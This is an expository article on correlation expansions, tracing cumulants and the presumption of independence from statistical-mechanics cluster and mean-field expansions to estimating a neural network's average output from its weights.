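# Explaining deep networks by adding correlation corrections to an assumption of independence

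## Assuming independence and measuring what it misses

Correlation expansions are a method for predicting what a neural network does on average from its weights, without running the network on examples. The method first treats the quantities inside the network as statistically independent. They almost never are, but the assumption makes the average easy to calculate, and correcting for correlations among the quantities can then make the estimate more accurate. Physicists have long used this approach for large collections of interacting particles. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, now applies it to networks. *ARC paper* (Jenner, 2022), a short summary by someone outside ARC, gives two reasons for the interest. The method might be used to estimate the probability of failures too rare for testing to find, and it might help distinguish outputs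 that look alike but are produced by different mechanisms.

### Networks, averages and sampling

The simplest networks, and the ones for which the theory is furthest along, are feedforward networks, or multilayer perceptrons. Such a network takes in a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers, each made up of n neurons. A neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a fixed activation function to the total. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total alone and replaces a negative one with zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The number that comes out is the neuron's activation, and the neuron is active on a given input if its total was positive. Put the weights of each layer into a matrix W and write φ for the activation function, applied to each entry separately. A network with two hidden layers is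 then the function

M(x) = W₃ φ(W₂ φ(W₁ x)).

The network's width is n, and its depth L is the number of hidden layers. The weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them until the outputs are useful. Most of the exact results concern networks whose weights are still random. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, draw each weight independently from a Gaussian (normal) distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n. This variance keeps the activations from growing or shrinking toward zero from layer to layer.

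The goal is to find E[M(X)], the network's average output when its weights are fixed and the entries of the input X are independent standard Gaussians. Much of the theory of wide networks instead fixes the input and averages over random weights, so it describes a typical network rather than the particular one being studied. An average loss can be written in the same form, at least when the loss depends only on the output, by treating the loss function as a final activation function.

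The usual way to estimate E[M(X)] is sampling, which means running the network on N random inputs and averaging the outputs. The mean squared error is the variance of a single output divided by N, so each further decimal digit of accuracy takes a hundred times as many runs. Sampling's great strength is that it requires no understanding of the network. Wu and colleagues compare it to estimating a definite integral by evaluating the function at random points, which always works, but anyone with a formula for the integral would use that instead. They call an estimate mechanistic if it comes from reasoning about how the weights transform the inputs and not from a sample of outputs, though the term has no formal definition yet.

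Correlation between neurons is the obstacle to a formula. Even when the inputs are independent, the totals of first-layer neurons are generally correlated, because those neurons all receive the same inputs. The next layer combines these correlated activations and produces further correlations.

### Two neurons

Suppose two neurons in the first layer have totals that are standard Gaussians with correlation r = 0.5. Each is active half the time, so if they were independent, both would be active with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25.

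The true answer is 1/3, and a little geometry shows why. Each neuron is active when the input lies on one side of a plane through the origin, the plane at right angles to that neuron's list of weights. For independent standard Gaussian inputs, the correlation between two totals is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights, and a cosine of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees. The inputs that activate both neurons therefore fill a wedge of 180 − 60 = 120 degrees. Since the inputs favour no direction, they land in the wedge a third of the time. For a general correlation r the same argument gives

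P(both active) = 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π).

The first term is the independence estimate, and the second is everything that independence leaves out. Expanding the arcsine in powers of r turns the second term into a series of corrections:

1/4 + r/(2π) + r³/(12π) + 3r⁵/(80π) + …

| Powers of r kept | Estimate at r = 0.5 | Estimate at r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| none (independence) | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| r | 0.3296 | 0.3932 |
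| r and r³ | 0.3329 | 0.4126 |
| r, r³ and r⁵ | 0.3333 | 0.4196 |
| all (exact) | 0.3333 | 0.4282 |

At r = 0.5, one correction removes about 95 percent of the error, and three leave less than a thousandth of it. At r = 0.9, three corrections leave an error more than a hundred times larger than at r = 0.5. The series still converges, but slowly, because powers of 0.9 shrink slowly. The accuracy of a truncation (stopping after finitely many terms) therefore depends on how strong the correlations are, which can't be determined from the independence estimate alone.

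None of this mathematics is new. Meyer (2009), in *The Bivariate Normal Copula*, traces the arcsine formula to Stieltjes in 1889 and the series to Mehler in 1866, in a version that allows each variable its own threshold. The mathematics carries over to networks quite directly. Wu and colleagues use a general formula for passing correlations through an activation function, and they note that the case of a step function with Gaussian inputs, which includes the two neurons, appeared in a 1941 statistics paper by Kendall.

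### The default and its corrections

The starting point of the example has a name. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, use "presumption of independence" for the rule that, when one knows nothing about how X and Y are related, one should estimate

E[XY] ≈ E[X] · E[Y]

and revise the estimate if somebody later points out a correlation. They do not present the rule as their own discovery. They credit a 2012 blog post by the mathematician Terence Tao, who described how number theorists guess at the truth of statements they cannot prove. Tao's "basic heuristic" treats events as independent if there is no obvious reason for a strong correlation between them. A more advanced version covers events with some known correlation: it treats them as independent once one has taken account of whatever causes that correlation. What Christiano and colleagues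 wanted to add was an algorithm, which they call a heuristic estimator, that would apply such rules mechanically.

Their main illustration, also Tao's, is the twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² such pairs up to N. They are not quite independent. If x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime, while divisibility by 3, 5 and so on lowers that chance. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30 percent. Assuming independence gives the same first estimate for x and x + 1, but it is far too high, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The two calculations look the same until someone notices the correlation. This is why Christiano and colleagues insist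 that a heuristic probability, even a probability of 1, measures only the uncertainty due to chance, not the possibility that someone has overlooked a relevant fact.

Another of their examples, a small logic circuit, is more like a network. It has three inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and it outputs 1 when exactly one of two AND gates outputs 1. If every gate is treated as independent, each AND gate has a 3/8 chance of being 1, and the circuit has a 30/64 chance, or about 0.47. The true chance is 0.25, because the output is 1 on only two of the eight possible inputs. The estimate is too high because the two AND gates share an input and so agree more often than independent gates would.

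To correct such estimates systematically, we need to know what to presume about the unknown correlations when we know only some of them. For example, if we know how each pair among three quantities is related, we need a natural guess about how all three are related. Christiano and colleagues regard this problem as the largest obstacle to formalizing heuristic arguments. Their provisional answer uses cumulants.

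### Moments and cumulants

A moment is the average of a product, such as E[XY] or E[XYZ]. Cumulants split a moment into pieces, with one piece for each way of dividing its variables into groups. The partition formula defines them:

E[X₁X₂⋯Xₖ] = the sum, over all partitions of {1, …, k} into groups, of the product of the cumulants κ of the groups.

The order of a cumulant is the number of variables in it, counted with repetition. For one, two and three variables the formula reads

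E[X] = κ(X)

E[XY] = κ(X)κ(Y) + κ(X,Y)

E[XYZ] = κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z) + κ(X,Y)κ(Z) + κ(X,Z)κ(Y) + κ(Y,Z)κ(X) + κ(X,Y,Z)

At each order only the last term is new, so one can solve for the cumulants one order at a time. The first cumulant is the mean. The second is E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], the covariance, or the variance when both variables are the same. The third is

κ(X,Y,Z) = E[XYZ] − E[XY]E[Z] − E[XZ]E[Y] − E[YZ]E[X] + 2E[X]E[Y]E[Z],

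which is simply E[XYZ] if all three means are zero. A joint cumulant measures the part of a correlation that smaller groups of the variables do not account for.

In this notation, the presumption of independence means keeping the first term on each line above and setting the rest to zero. For the two neurons, let A be 1 when the first neuron is active and 0 otherwise, and define B the same way for the second. Then E[AB] = κ(A)κ(B) + κ(A,B) = 1/4 + 1/12. We can compute the 1/12, a cumulant of the outputs, from the correlation of the inputs using the series in r.

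Two properties make cumulants the right bookkeeping for corrections to independence, and both follow from an equivalent definition. Write

K(t₁, …, tₖ) = ln E[exp(t₁X₁ + … + tₖXₖ)].

The joint cumulant κ(X₁, …, Xₖ) is the coefficient of t₁t₂⋯tₖ in the power series of K. If the variables split into two groups that are independent of each other, the expectation in K factors into one part for each group, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. Each part of the sum contains only its own group's t's, so no term contains all of them, and the joint cumulant is zero. A nonzero joint cumulant therefore shows that the variables cannot be split into two independent groups. Moments lack this property, because E[XY] is nonzero for independent X and Y unless one of their means is zero.

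The second property is that K is a polynomial of degree two for jointly Gaussian variables. The means are the coefficients of its linear terms, and the variances and covariances determine the quadratic ones. All cumulants above order two are therefore zero, and the higher cumulants of any other distribution measure how it departs from a Gaussian. This is also why one number, r, was enough to determine everything about the two neurons.

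Christiano and colleagues extend the presumption of independence to larger groups by setting the joint cumulant of k variables to zero unless someone has pointed out an interaction among them that goes beyond their smaller groups. For three variables with known means and covariances, the estimate of E[XYZ] is then the first four terms of the formula, the same as if the variables were jointly Gaussian. They think this rule is better than nothing but not right in general, because it can give a negative estimate for the average of a square. Part of the problem is that no distribution has a highest nonzero cumulant of order greater than two. Dropping every cumulant above order two leaves those of a Gaussian, but dropping only those above order three or four leaves a list that no distribution has, unless the remaining cumulants above order two are all zero.

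### Three signs

Covariances can be zero across the board while the variables determine one another completely. Let X and Y be fair random signs, each +1 or −1 with probability 1/2 and independent of each other, and let Z = XY. All three means are zero. So are all three covariances; for instance, E[XZ] = E[X²Y] = E[Y] = 0. Any two of the three signs are in fact fully independent, since knowing X says nothing about Z as long as Y is unknown. But XYZ = X²Y² = 1 every time, so

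E[XYZ] = κ(X,Y,Z) = 1.

The independence estimate of E[XYZ] is 0, and correcting it with the exact value of every covariance still gives 0. Adding the third cumulant gives the whole answer. Probabilities have the same gap. All three signs are +1 a quarter of the time, but any estimate that stops at pairwise correlations gives one eighth.

A network can produce this pattern with two neurons and a constant, because XY equals |X + Y| − 1 for signs and an absolute value is the sum of two ReLUs. The pattern also extends beyond three variables. Take k signs, all random and independent except the last, which is the product of the others. Any k − 1 of them are independent, so every joint cumulant of a smaller group of different signs is zero, but the joint cumulant of all k is 1. An estimate that stops at any given order therefore entirely misses a parity of this kind one order higher. This means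 that the size of the last correction is not a reliable guide to the remaining error. In the earlier two-neuron example, each correction was much smaller than the one before, but here the second-order corrections are exactly zero and the third-order one is as large as it could be.

The number of cumulants grows too fast to include every order. A layer of 256 neurons has 32,896 variances and covariances, about 2.8 million third-order cumulants and about 183 million fourth-order ones. Very few of them may matter for a given output. Christiano and colleagues therefore also consider estimators that take advice, which is a list of the groups of variables whose cumulants are worth tracking, and assume all other cumulants are zero. For the three signs, it is enough to list the variances of X and Y and the one triple.

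## How statistical mechanics corrects for interactions

If the molecules in a gas did not affect one another, its pressure at a given temperature would be proportional to its density, which is the ideal gas law. But molecules attract and repel one another at close range, which correlates their positions, so real gases depart from the law. In the late 1930s the physicist Joseph Mayer began to calculate these departures systematically while studying how gases condense. His method, the cluster expansion, starts from independent particles and adds a term for each connected group of interacting ones.

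### Turning interactions into graphs

At equilibrium, the probability of an arrangement of particles with energy E is proportional to exp(−βE), its Boltzmann factor. Here β is one over the temperature T, in units that make Boltzmann's constant 1. If the energy is a sum of contributions u from pairs of particles, the Boltzmann factor is a product with one factor, exp(−βu), for each pair. Independence would need a product with one factor for each particle. Mayer's step was to write each pair's factor as

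exp(−βuᵢⱼ) = 1 + fᵢⱼ.

The 1 is what the pair would contribute without any interaction, and f is the correction, which is close to zero unless the two particles are near each other. For three particles, multiplying out gives

(1 + f₁₂)(1 + f₁₃)(1 + f₂₃) = 1 + (f₁₂ + f₁₃ + f₂₃) + (f₁₂f₁₃ + f₁₂f₂₃ + f₁₃f₂₃) + f₁₂f₁₃f₂₃.

Each of the eight terms corresponds to a graph with a dot for every particle and a line for every f. The term 1 corresponds to three unconnected dots. In the next three graphs, a line connects two of the dots, and in the last four, all three dots are connected. The number of graphs soon becomes unmanageable as particles are added. Ten particles form 45 pairs, so the product has 2⁴⁵ terms, about 35 trillion.

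The pressure comes from the partition function Ξ, which adds up the Boltzmann factors of all arrangements of any number of particles in a container of volume V. Each particle also brings a factor z, the activity, which measures how readily the container takes in particles from its surroundings. (It has nothing to do with a neuron's activation.) Without interactions, z would equal the density. Up to three particles,

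Ξ = 1 + zV + (z²/2)(V² + F) + (z³/6)(V³ + 3VF + C) + …

F is the integral of f₁₂ over all positions of two particles, and C is the sum of the integrals for the four connected three-particle graphs. The term 3VF comes from the three graphs with one line and one unconnected dot. Each contributes VF because the unconnected particle can be anywhere in the volume V.

In a large container, β times the pressure p is ln Ξ divided by V. Expanding the logarithm with ln(1 + y) = y − y²/2 + y³/3 − … gives

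ln Ξ = zV + (z²/2)F + (z³/6)C + …

Every term from a disconnected graph has dropped out. At second order, for instance, the V² in Ξ cancels against the square of zV.

This happens at every order because particles in different pieces of a graph share no f, so the graph's total is the product of the totals of its pieces. Summing over all graphs then means choosing any number k of connected pieces and multiplying their totals, with a factor 1/k! because the order of choosing doesn't matter. This gives the exponential series, so Ξ is the exponential of the sum over connected graphs, and its logarithm is the sum itself. *Cluster Expansion* (Friedli and Velenik, 2017) gives the full proof. Joint cumulants of variables that split into independent groups vanish for the same reason, and diagrams for a neural network's activations follow the same rule.

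A connected graph's total grows in proportion to V, because once one particle is placed, the others must be nearby. The graph therefore contributes an amount to the pressure that doesn't depend on V. The totals of disconnected graphs grow like V² or faster, and they would dominate the sum without the cancellation.

### Rods on a line

A one-dimensional gas makes a good test, because physicists can solve it exactly. Rods of length a slide along a line and cannot overlap, but they have no other effect on one another. For two rods, f is −1 if they would overlap and 0 if not. N rods on a line of length L leave a length L − Na free, and the gaps between them behave like the gaps between N independent points on a line of that shorter length. The ideal gas law for the points then gives βp = N/(L − Na). Write ρ = N/L for the density and x = aρ for the fraction of the line that the rods fill. The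 ratio of the pressure to its ideal value is

βp/ρ = 1/(1 − x) = 1 + x + x² + x³ + …

At x = 0.5, the partial sums are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and the true value is 2, so each new term halves the error. The series converges for every x below 1, the value at which the rods fill the line, but it converges slowly near that point. At x = 0.9, it takes 44 terms to come within one percent of the true value.

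The logarithm of Ξ, however, gives the pressure in powers of the activity and not of the density. Jansen (2015), in *Cluster and virial expansions for the multi-species Tonks gas*, worked out exactly where both series converge for mixtures of rods. When all the rods have length a, the pressure satisfies βp = z exp(−aβp), and the activity series is

βp = z − az² + (3/2)a²z³ − (8/3)a³z⁴ + …

The series in the activity z converges only up to z = 1/(ea), where e is about 2.718. At that activity the rods fill only about 22 percent of the line. The table gives each series' estimate of the ratio of the pressure to its ideal value.

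| Terms kept | Density series, x = 0.1 | Activity series, x = 0.1 | Density series, x = 0.5 | Activity series, x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.242 | 1.000 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 1.100 | 1.088 | 1.500 | −9.3 |
| 3 | 1.110 | 1.116 | 1.750 | 50.9 |
| 4 | 1.111 | 1.110 | 1.875 | −240.3 |
| all (exact) | 1.111 | 1.111 | 2.000 | 2.000 |

The two series contain the same information. The density is ρ = z · d(βp)/dz = z − 2az² + …, and solving for z gives z = ρ + 2aρ² + …. Substituting this into the pressure series z − az² + … gives ρ + aρ² + …, the start of the density series. In the same way, the first four coefficients of either series determine the first four of the other. At x = 0.5, four correct coefficients therefore give 1.875 or −240, depending on the variable.

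The pressure of the gas is a smooth function of z for every positive z, so there is no phase transition at z = 1/(ea). The activity series fails to converge beyond this point because of a singularity at negative z. Solving the exact relation for z gives z = βp exp(aβp), which has a minimum of −1/(ea) at βp = −1/a, so no real pressure corresponds to a lower z. No gas has a negative activity, but a power series around zero converges inside a circle in the complex plane, and that circle cannot extend past the nearest singular point, even an unphysical one. *Convergence of cluster and virial expansions for repulsive classical gases* (2019) treats the problem for repulsive particles in general. It derives the density coefficients directly, without going through the activity series, so its convergence bounds need not be subject to that series' limits.

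The gap can be far wider for mixtures. Jansen shows that, for a mixture of rods of every whole-number length, the activity series converges only if the activities of long rods shrink exponentially with length. Yet the gas can remain an ordinary fluid, with a convergent density series, even when those activities grow exponentially.

Density is not always the better variable, though. *Mayer and virial series at low temperature* (2011) finds that in some cold gases the density series stops converging first, at roughly the density where the gas changes from single particles to bound groups. When a series diverges, the cause may therefore be the choice of variable more than the system.

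### A condition that guarantees convergence

Most systems have no exact solution to show where a series converges, but in 1986 Roman Kotecký and David Preiss published a convergence test that doesn't need one. It applies to any system that can be described as a collection of objects γ, each with a weight w(γ), in which some pairs are incompatible, meaning that they cannot both be present. One example is the Ising model, the standard simple model of a magnet, in a strong field. The model is a grid of spins, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1). If the field favours up, the objects are the islands of down spins, and two islands are incompatible if they overlap or touch, because they would then be a single island.

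The series for ln Ξ converges absolutely if one can assign a positive number c(γ) to every object so that, for each object γ*,

Σ |w(γ)| exp(c(γ)) ≤ c(γ*),

where the sum runs over all objects γ that are incompatible with γ*, including γ* itself. In words, the objects that could get in the way of any given object must have a small total weight, even after an exponential penalty for their size.

Because the condition sums absolute values, positive and negative weights cannot cancel. The exponential factor is the most demanding part, because c(γ) normally grows with the size of γ. The weights must therefore fall exponentially with size, fast enough to outweigh the growing number of possible shapes. The sum includes only objects incompatible with a given one, so the condition is local and limits the crowding around that object, however large the whole system is. The limit on the right-hand side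 is higher for larger objects because they have more places where a conflict can occur. When objects conflict only by overlapping, it is enough to check single points. *Cluster expansion methods in rigorous statistical mechanics* (Procacci, 2023) uses this form of the condition, in which the weights of all objects through any given point, each multiplied by exp(c · size), must add up to at most c.

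A series that fails the test may still converge. Friedli and Velenik show this with a single object of weight z, for which Ξ = 1 + z. The condition becomes |z| exp(c) ≤ c. With the best choice, c = 1, the test guarantees convergence up to |z| = 1/e, or about 0.37, but the series for ln(1 + z) converges whenever |z| is below 1. For the two-dimensional magnet, their estimates guarantee convergence once the field, measured relative to the temperature, exceeds about 4.2, although a theorem of Lee and Yang implies that the series converges for every positive field. Ueltschi's *Cluster expansions and correlation functions* extends the criterion to particles in continuous space. Applied to the rods, the extended criterion covers half of the true range. Later criteria, including the one in *Cluster expansion for abstract polymer models. New bounds from an old approach*, narrow the gap between the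 guaranteed and true ranges.

### Why series fail at phase transitions

Inside its circle of convergence, a power series sums to a smooth function. At a phase transition, the pressure of an infinitely large system has a kink or a subtler break in smoothness, so no power series that starts on one side can converge past it. ln Ξ is singular exactly where Ξ is zero. In a finite system with positive weights, these zeros lie at negative or complex parameter values that no experiment could reach.

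Two spins S₁ and S₂ with a coupling J show how such a zero limits a series. If the spins were independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, the average of exp(βJS₁S₂) would be cosh(βJ). Its logarithm is smooth for every real temperature, but cosh is zero at iπ/2, so the series in powers of βJ converges only for βJ below π/2, or about 1.57. Larger systems have more zeros, and at a phase transition these approach the real values of the parameter. Friedli and Velenik point out that a convergent expansion rules out nearby zeros, and that for the Ising model the absence of such zeros implies a single phase. Convergence is therefore hard to prove near a transition and impossible to prove at one.

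The starting point of an expansion can change. For a magnet without a field, Friedli and Velenik use one expansion at high temperature, which starts from independent spins, and another at low temperature, which starts from a state in which every spin points up. The low-temperature expansion describes other states by the boundaries around regions of flipped spins. A boundary γ of length |γ| has weight exp(−2β|γ|), so long boundaries are rare at low temperature. Friedli and Velenik prove convergence at very high and very low temperatures, but not around the critical temperature, where the magnet changes phase.

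In the cold magnet, nearly all the spins point up, so the average of SᵢSⱼ stays well above zero however far apart the two spins are. Most of this average comes from the means rather than from correlation between the spins. The covariance, which subtracts the product of the means, falls off exponentially with distance. A highly ordered system can therefore be close to a system of independent spins with the same means.

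### Expanding around mean-field theory

A second type of expansion builds the means in from the start. Take N spins with energy H = −Σ JᵢⱼSᵢSⱼ, where the sum runs over all pairs. At infinite temperature β is zero and the spins are independent with mean zero. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare expand the logarithm of the partition function Z around this point:

ln Z = ln Z₀ − β⟨H⟩₀ + (β²/2)(⟨H²⟩₀ − ⟨H⟩₀²) − …

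The brackets ⟨ ⟩₀ denote averages over independent spins, and Z₀ is the partition function of those spins. The corrections are the cumulants of the energy when the spins are independent. The order of a term is the number of times the energy appears in it.

In 1982 Timm Plefka changed the starting point. He gave each spin a mean mᵢ and held it there as β increased, by adjusting a separate field on each spin. The expansion in β then describes what interactions do at fixed means, and the means themselves are chosen last, to minimize the free energy. Antoine Georges and Jonathan Yedidia found a systematic way to compute the higher orders in 1991. Zamponi (2010), in *Mean field theory of spin glasses*, carries out the calculation to third order. Without any outside field, the first terms of −β times the free energy are

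order 0: Σ s(mᵢ)

order 1: β Σ Jᵢⱼmᵢmⱼ

order 2: (β²/2) Σ Jᵢⱼ²(1 − mᵢ²)(1 − mⱼ²)

The first sum runs over spins and the other two over pairs, and s(m) is the entropy of a single spin with mean m. The first-order term replaces the average of SᵢSⱼ with mᵢmⱼ, which is the presumption of independence. Since 1 − mᵢ² is the variance of Sᵢ, the second-order term measures how much the interaction energy would fluctuate if the spins were independent, excluding fluctuations due to single spins. For two spins with zero means, the first-order term is zero and the exact correction is ln cosh(βJ). At βJ = 0.5, the exact correction is 0.120 and the second-order term is 0.125.

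Stopping at order one and minimizing the free energy gives

mᵢ = tanh(β Σⱼ Jᵢⱼmⱼ).

This is naive mean-field theory, in which each spin responds to the means of the others as if they were a fixed outside field. With order two, the equations become

mᵢ = tanh(β[Σⱼ Jᵢⱼmⱼ − βmᵢ Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ²(1 − mⱼ²)]).

David Thouless, Philip Anderson and Richard Palmer had reached these equations by another route in 1977, and physicists call them the TAP equations. They add the Onsager reaction term to naive mean-field theory. Spin i acts on spin j with strength Jᵢⱼmᵢ, which shifts the mean of j by β(1 − mⱼ²) times that amount, and the shift acts back on i through Jᵢⱼ. Naive mean-field theory treats this feedback as an outside influence on i, and the Onsager term removes it. *Low energy excitations of vector spin glasses* (2023) describes the term as the mean reaction of the other spins to the polarizing effect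 of spin i.

How many orders are necessary depends on the couplings. In a magnet where every pair has the same coupling 1/N, there are about N²/2 pairs, and each contributes about 1/N² at order two. Their total stays fixed while the free energy grows with N, so order one is exact in the limit of large N. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, the standard model of a spin glass (a magnet whose couplings have random signs), the couplings are independent with mean 0 and variance 1/N. Squaring them removes their signs, so the sum of the order-two terms is proportional to N and cannot be ignored. At order three, the main terms multiply three couplings around a triangle of spins. These products have random signs and largely cancel, so their contribution per spin vanishes as N grows.

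Maillard, Foini and colleagues point out in *High-temperature Expansions and Message Passing Algorithms* (2019) that this early stop depends on the couplings being independent. In the Hopfield model, an early model of memory in neural networks, the couplings are correlated because they encode stored patterns, so higher orders matter too. For a broad class of correlated random couplings, they find that the only higher-order terms that survive are those in which the couplings form a single closed loop. They sum the whole series and conjecture that the result is exact at high temperature when N is large.

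### Where the spin-glass series is valid

For the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, Plefka found that his expansion requires

1 − β²(1 − 2q₂ + q₄) > 0,

where q₂ and q₄ are the averages of mᵢ² and mᵢ⁴ over all the spins. An equivalent statement is that β² times the average of (1 − mᵢ²)² must be below 1. Strong coupling relative to the temperature makes this harder to satisfy, and spins that are nearly fixed in one direction make it easier. When all the means are zero, the condition is simply T > 1, and T = 1 is the temperature at which the model becomes a spin glass.

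*The TAP-Plefka variational principle for the spherical SK model* (2018) reports that researchers believe the condition is necessary but do not know whether it is sufficient. In *The marginal stability of the metastable TAP states* (2020), Plefka argues for a second condition, T² − 2q₂ + 2q₄ > 0, which he acknowledges is controversial. He thinks that even the two conditions together probably don't guarantee convergence.

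The truncated formula still gives finite values outside its valid range. Zamponi considers the state in which all the means are zero. This state is unstable below T = 1, but the second-order formula makes it look stable at every temperature. The formula also gives an entropy of ln 2 − β²/4 per spin, which is negative below a temperature of about 0.60. That is impossible for spins with only two states each. Between 0.60 and 1 the entropy is positive, so its sign doesn't reveal the error.

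The series can also give the wrong answer where it converges. Maillard and colleagues analyse a related model in which the spins are real numbers whose squares add up to a fixed total. With independent Gaussian couplings and all means at zero, the series ends at β², so it cannot diverge, but the exact solution changes form at β = 1. At β = 2, apart from a constant common to both, their formulas give 1.50 per spin for the series and 1.40 for the true logarithm of the partition function. The expansion describes the system only up to the first point where the true function stops being smooth, even if the series still converges beyond it.

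One can still detect the failure of the TAP equations without the exact answer. Plefka showed in *Modified TAP equations for the SK spin glass* that the equations assume a value for how strongly a spin's mean responds to a small field on that spin. The assumed response, averaged over the spins, is β(1 − q₂). One can also derive this response from the equations themselves, and the two values agree if and only if his first condition holds. For example, with all means zero at T = 0.5, the assumed response is 2 and the derived one is 0.5. In Plefka's modified equations, the response is an unknown to solve for, and the zero-mean state is correctly unstable below T = 1.

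## Passing correlations through a network layer by layer

In a magnet, every spin acts on the others and they act back on it, which is why the TAP equations need the Onsager term. A feedforward network has no such loops because each layer depends only on the one before it. Cumulant propagation can therefore start from the known input distribution and work forward. Given the weights, the activation function, the cumulants of the input distribution and a maximum order K, it estimates each layer's cumulants up to order K from those of the layer before, then returns the estimated mean of every output.

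### One set of weights, many inputs

The cumulants here describe how activations vary across inputs while the weights stay fixed. Averaging over the weights instead gives different results. In a wide random network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and weights of variance 2/n, the average of an output over the weights is exactly zero for any fixed input, because the last layer's weights are as likely to be negative as positive. But a particular network's average output over its inputs is usually not zero, and it varies between networks with a standard deviation of about 0.80. A weight-averaged theory can only give that spread, not the average for a particular network, which cumulant propagation estimates.

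Correlations also depend on whether the weights or the input varies. For a fixed input, the totals of two first-layer neurons are independent over the random choice of weights. Once the weights are fixed and the input varies, their correlation is typically about 1/√n in size, or 0.1 in a layer of 100 neurons. Wu and colleagues call the fixed-weight average "quenched", a physics term for averages that hold random couplings fixed.

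*Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions* (Fischer, René and colleagues, 2022) gives another reason to keep the weights fixed. In the limit of infinite width, the theory that averages over weights compares two images only through the dot product of their pixels. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way leaves these dot products unchanged, so the theory cannot show how a network uses the arrangement of pixels within an image.

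### Multiplying by the weights

Write X for the activations of one layer and Z = WX for the totals of the next. Every total is a weighted sum of activations, and a joint cumulant is linear in each of its variables. At order three, for example,

κ(Zᵢ, Zⱼ, Zₖ) = Σ Wᵢₛ Wⱼₜ Wₖᵤ κ(Xₛ, Xₜ, Xᵤ),

where the sum runs over all s, t and u. At order r there are r copies of W. For a mean vector μ and a covariance matrix Σ, this is the familiar rule that μ becomes Wμ and Σ becomes WΣWᵀ. The step introduces no error of its own, and it never mixes orders. If the neurons have bias terms, these only shift the means.

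The difficulty is the amount of computation. The cumulants of order r form a tensor, an array of nʳ numbers. The most efficient simple method multiplies in one copy of W at a time. Each of the nʳ new entries is a sum of n products, so each copy takes about nʳ⁺¹ multiplications. At width 256, each copy takes 17 million multiplications for the covariances, 4.3 billion for the third-order cumulants and 1.1 trillion for the fourth-order ones. Using the symmetry of the tensors reduces these counts, but only by a constant factor. By comparison, passing a single input through the same layer takes 65,536 multiplications.

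### Applying the activation function

The activation function does mix orders. Fischer and colleagues illustrate this with φ(z) = z + αz². If a total has mean μ and variance σ², the mean activation is

μ + αμ² + ασ²,

so part of the variance becomes part of the mean. A network can use this to separate classes of inputs that have the same mean. In one of their tasks, two classes of two-number inputs both have mean zero, and each number has variance 0.3 in both classes. The covariance between the two numbers is +0.25 in one class and −0.25 in the other. A neuron that adds the two numbers has a total with variance 0.3 + 0.3 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.1 for the first class and 0.1 for the second. With α = 0.5, its mean activation is then 0.55 or 0.05. The weights have turned a difference in covariance into a difference in variance, and the activation function has turned that into a difference in means.

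For other activation functions, one could try a Taylor series, but the ReLU has none at zero, where its slope jumps. Even for smooth functions, a neuron's mean and variance don't shrink as the network gets wider, so infinitely many terms of a Taylor series can matter equally. Wu and colleagues use a Hermite expansion instead. It is built from the polynomials

He₀(x) = 1, He₁(x) = x, He₂(x) = x² − 1, He₃(x) = x³ − 3x, …

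which are uncorrelated with one another when x is a standard Gaussian. Let Y be a Gaussian with the same mean μ and variance σ² as the neuron's total. The neuron's k-th Hermite coefficient is

h(k) = σ⁻ᵏ E[φ(Y) Heₖ((Y − μ)/σ)],

and the expansion is

φ(z) = Σ h(k) σᵏ Heₖ((z − μ)/σ) / k!.

Integration by parts shows that h(k) is also the k-th derivative of E[φ(Y)] with respect to μ. So h(0) is the mean activation that a Gaussian total would produce, and h(1) is the rate at which this mean rises with μ. For a ReLU, h(1) is the probability that the neuron is active. When μ = 0 and σ = 1, the ReLU's coefficients are h(0) = 0.399, h(1) = 0.5, h(2) = 0.399, h(3) = 0 and h(4) = −0.399.

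The coefficients include every effect of a neuron's own mean and variance on its activation, leaving only the effects of correlations between neurons and of any departure from a Gaussian distribution. Plefka's expansion for magnets similarly includes each spin's mean before it adds interactions.

### The diagram summation formula

Wu and colleagues collect these remaining effects in one formula. To find a joint cumulant of r activations, draw a circle for each of the r neurons and put kᵢ dots in the i-th circle. Then divide all the dots into groups, which may span several circles. One such division is a diagram. Writing hᵢ(k) for the coefficients of neuron i, the formula is

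κ(φ(Z₁), …, φ(Zᵣ)) = Σ [h₁(k₁)/k₁!] ⋯ [hᵣ(kᵣ)/kᵣ!] × (the product, over the groups, of the joint cumulant of each group),

summed over all choices of k₁, …, kᵣ and all the diagrams that count. A group with two dots in circle 1 and one in circle 2, for example, contributes κ(Z₁, Z₁, Z₂).

A diagram counts only if it is connected and has no self-loops. It is connected if one can get from any dot to any other by moving within circles and within groups. A self-loop here is a group of one or two dots that lies inside a single circle. Such a group would contribute the mean or variance of one neuron, which the Hermite coefficients already include. A group of three or more dots inside one circle is allowed, because it measures how that neuron's total departs from a Gaussian.

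With a single neuron, the formula gives its mean activation:

E[φ(Z)] = h(0) + h(3)κ₃/6 + h(4)κ₄/24 + …

where κ₃ and κ₄ are the third and fourth cumulants of Z. (The first term comes from the diagram with no dots.) Suppose that the total of a ReLU neuron is not Gaussian but uniform between −√3 and √3, so that it still has mean 0 and variance 1. Its third cumulant is 0 and its fourth is −1.2. The Gaussian estimate of the mean activation is 0.399, the fourth-order term raises it to 0.419, and the true value is 0.433.

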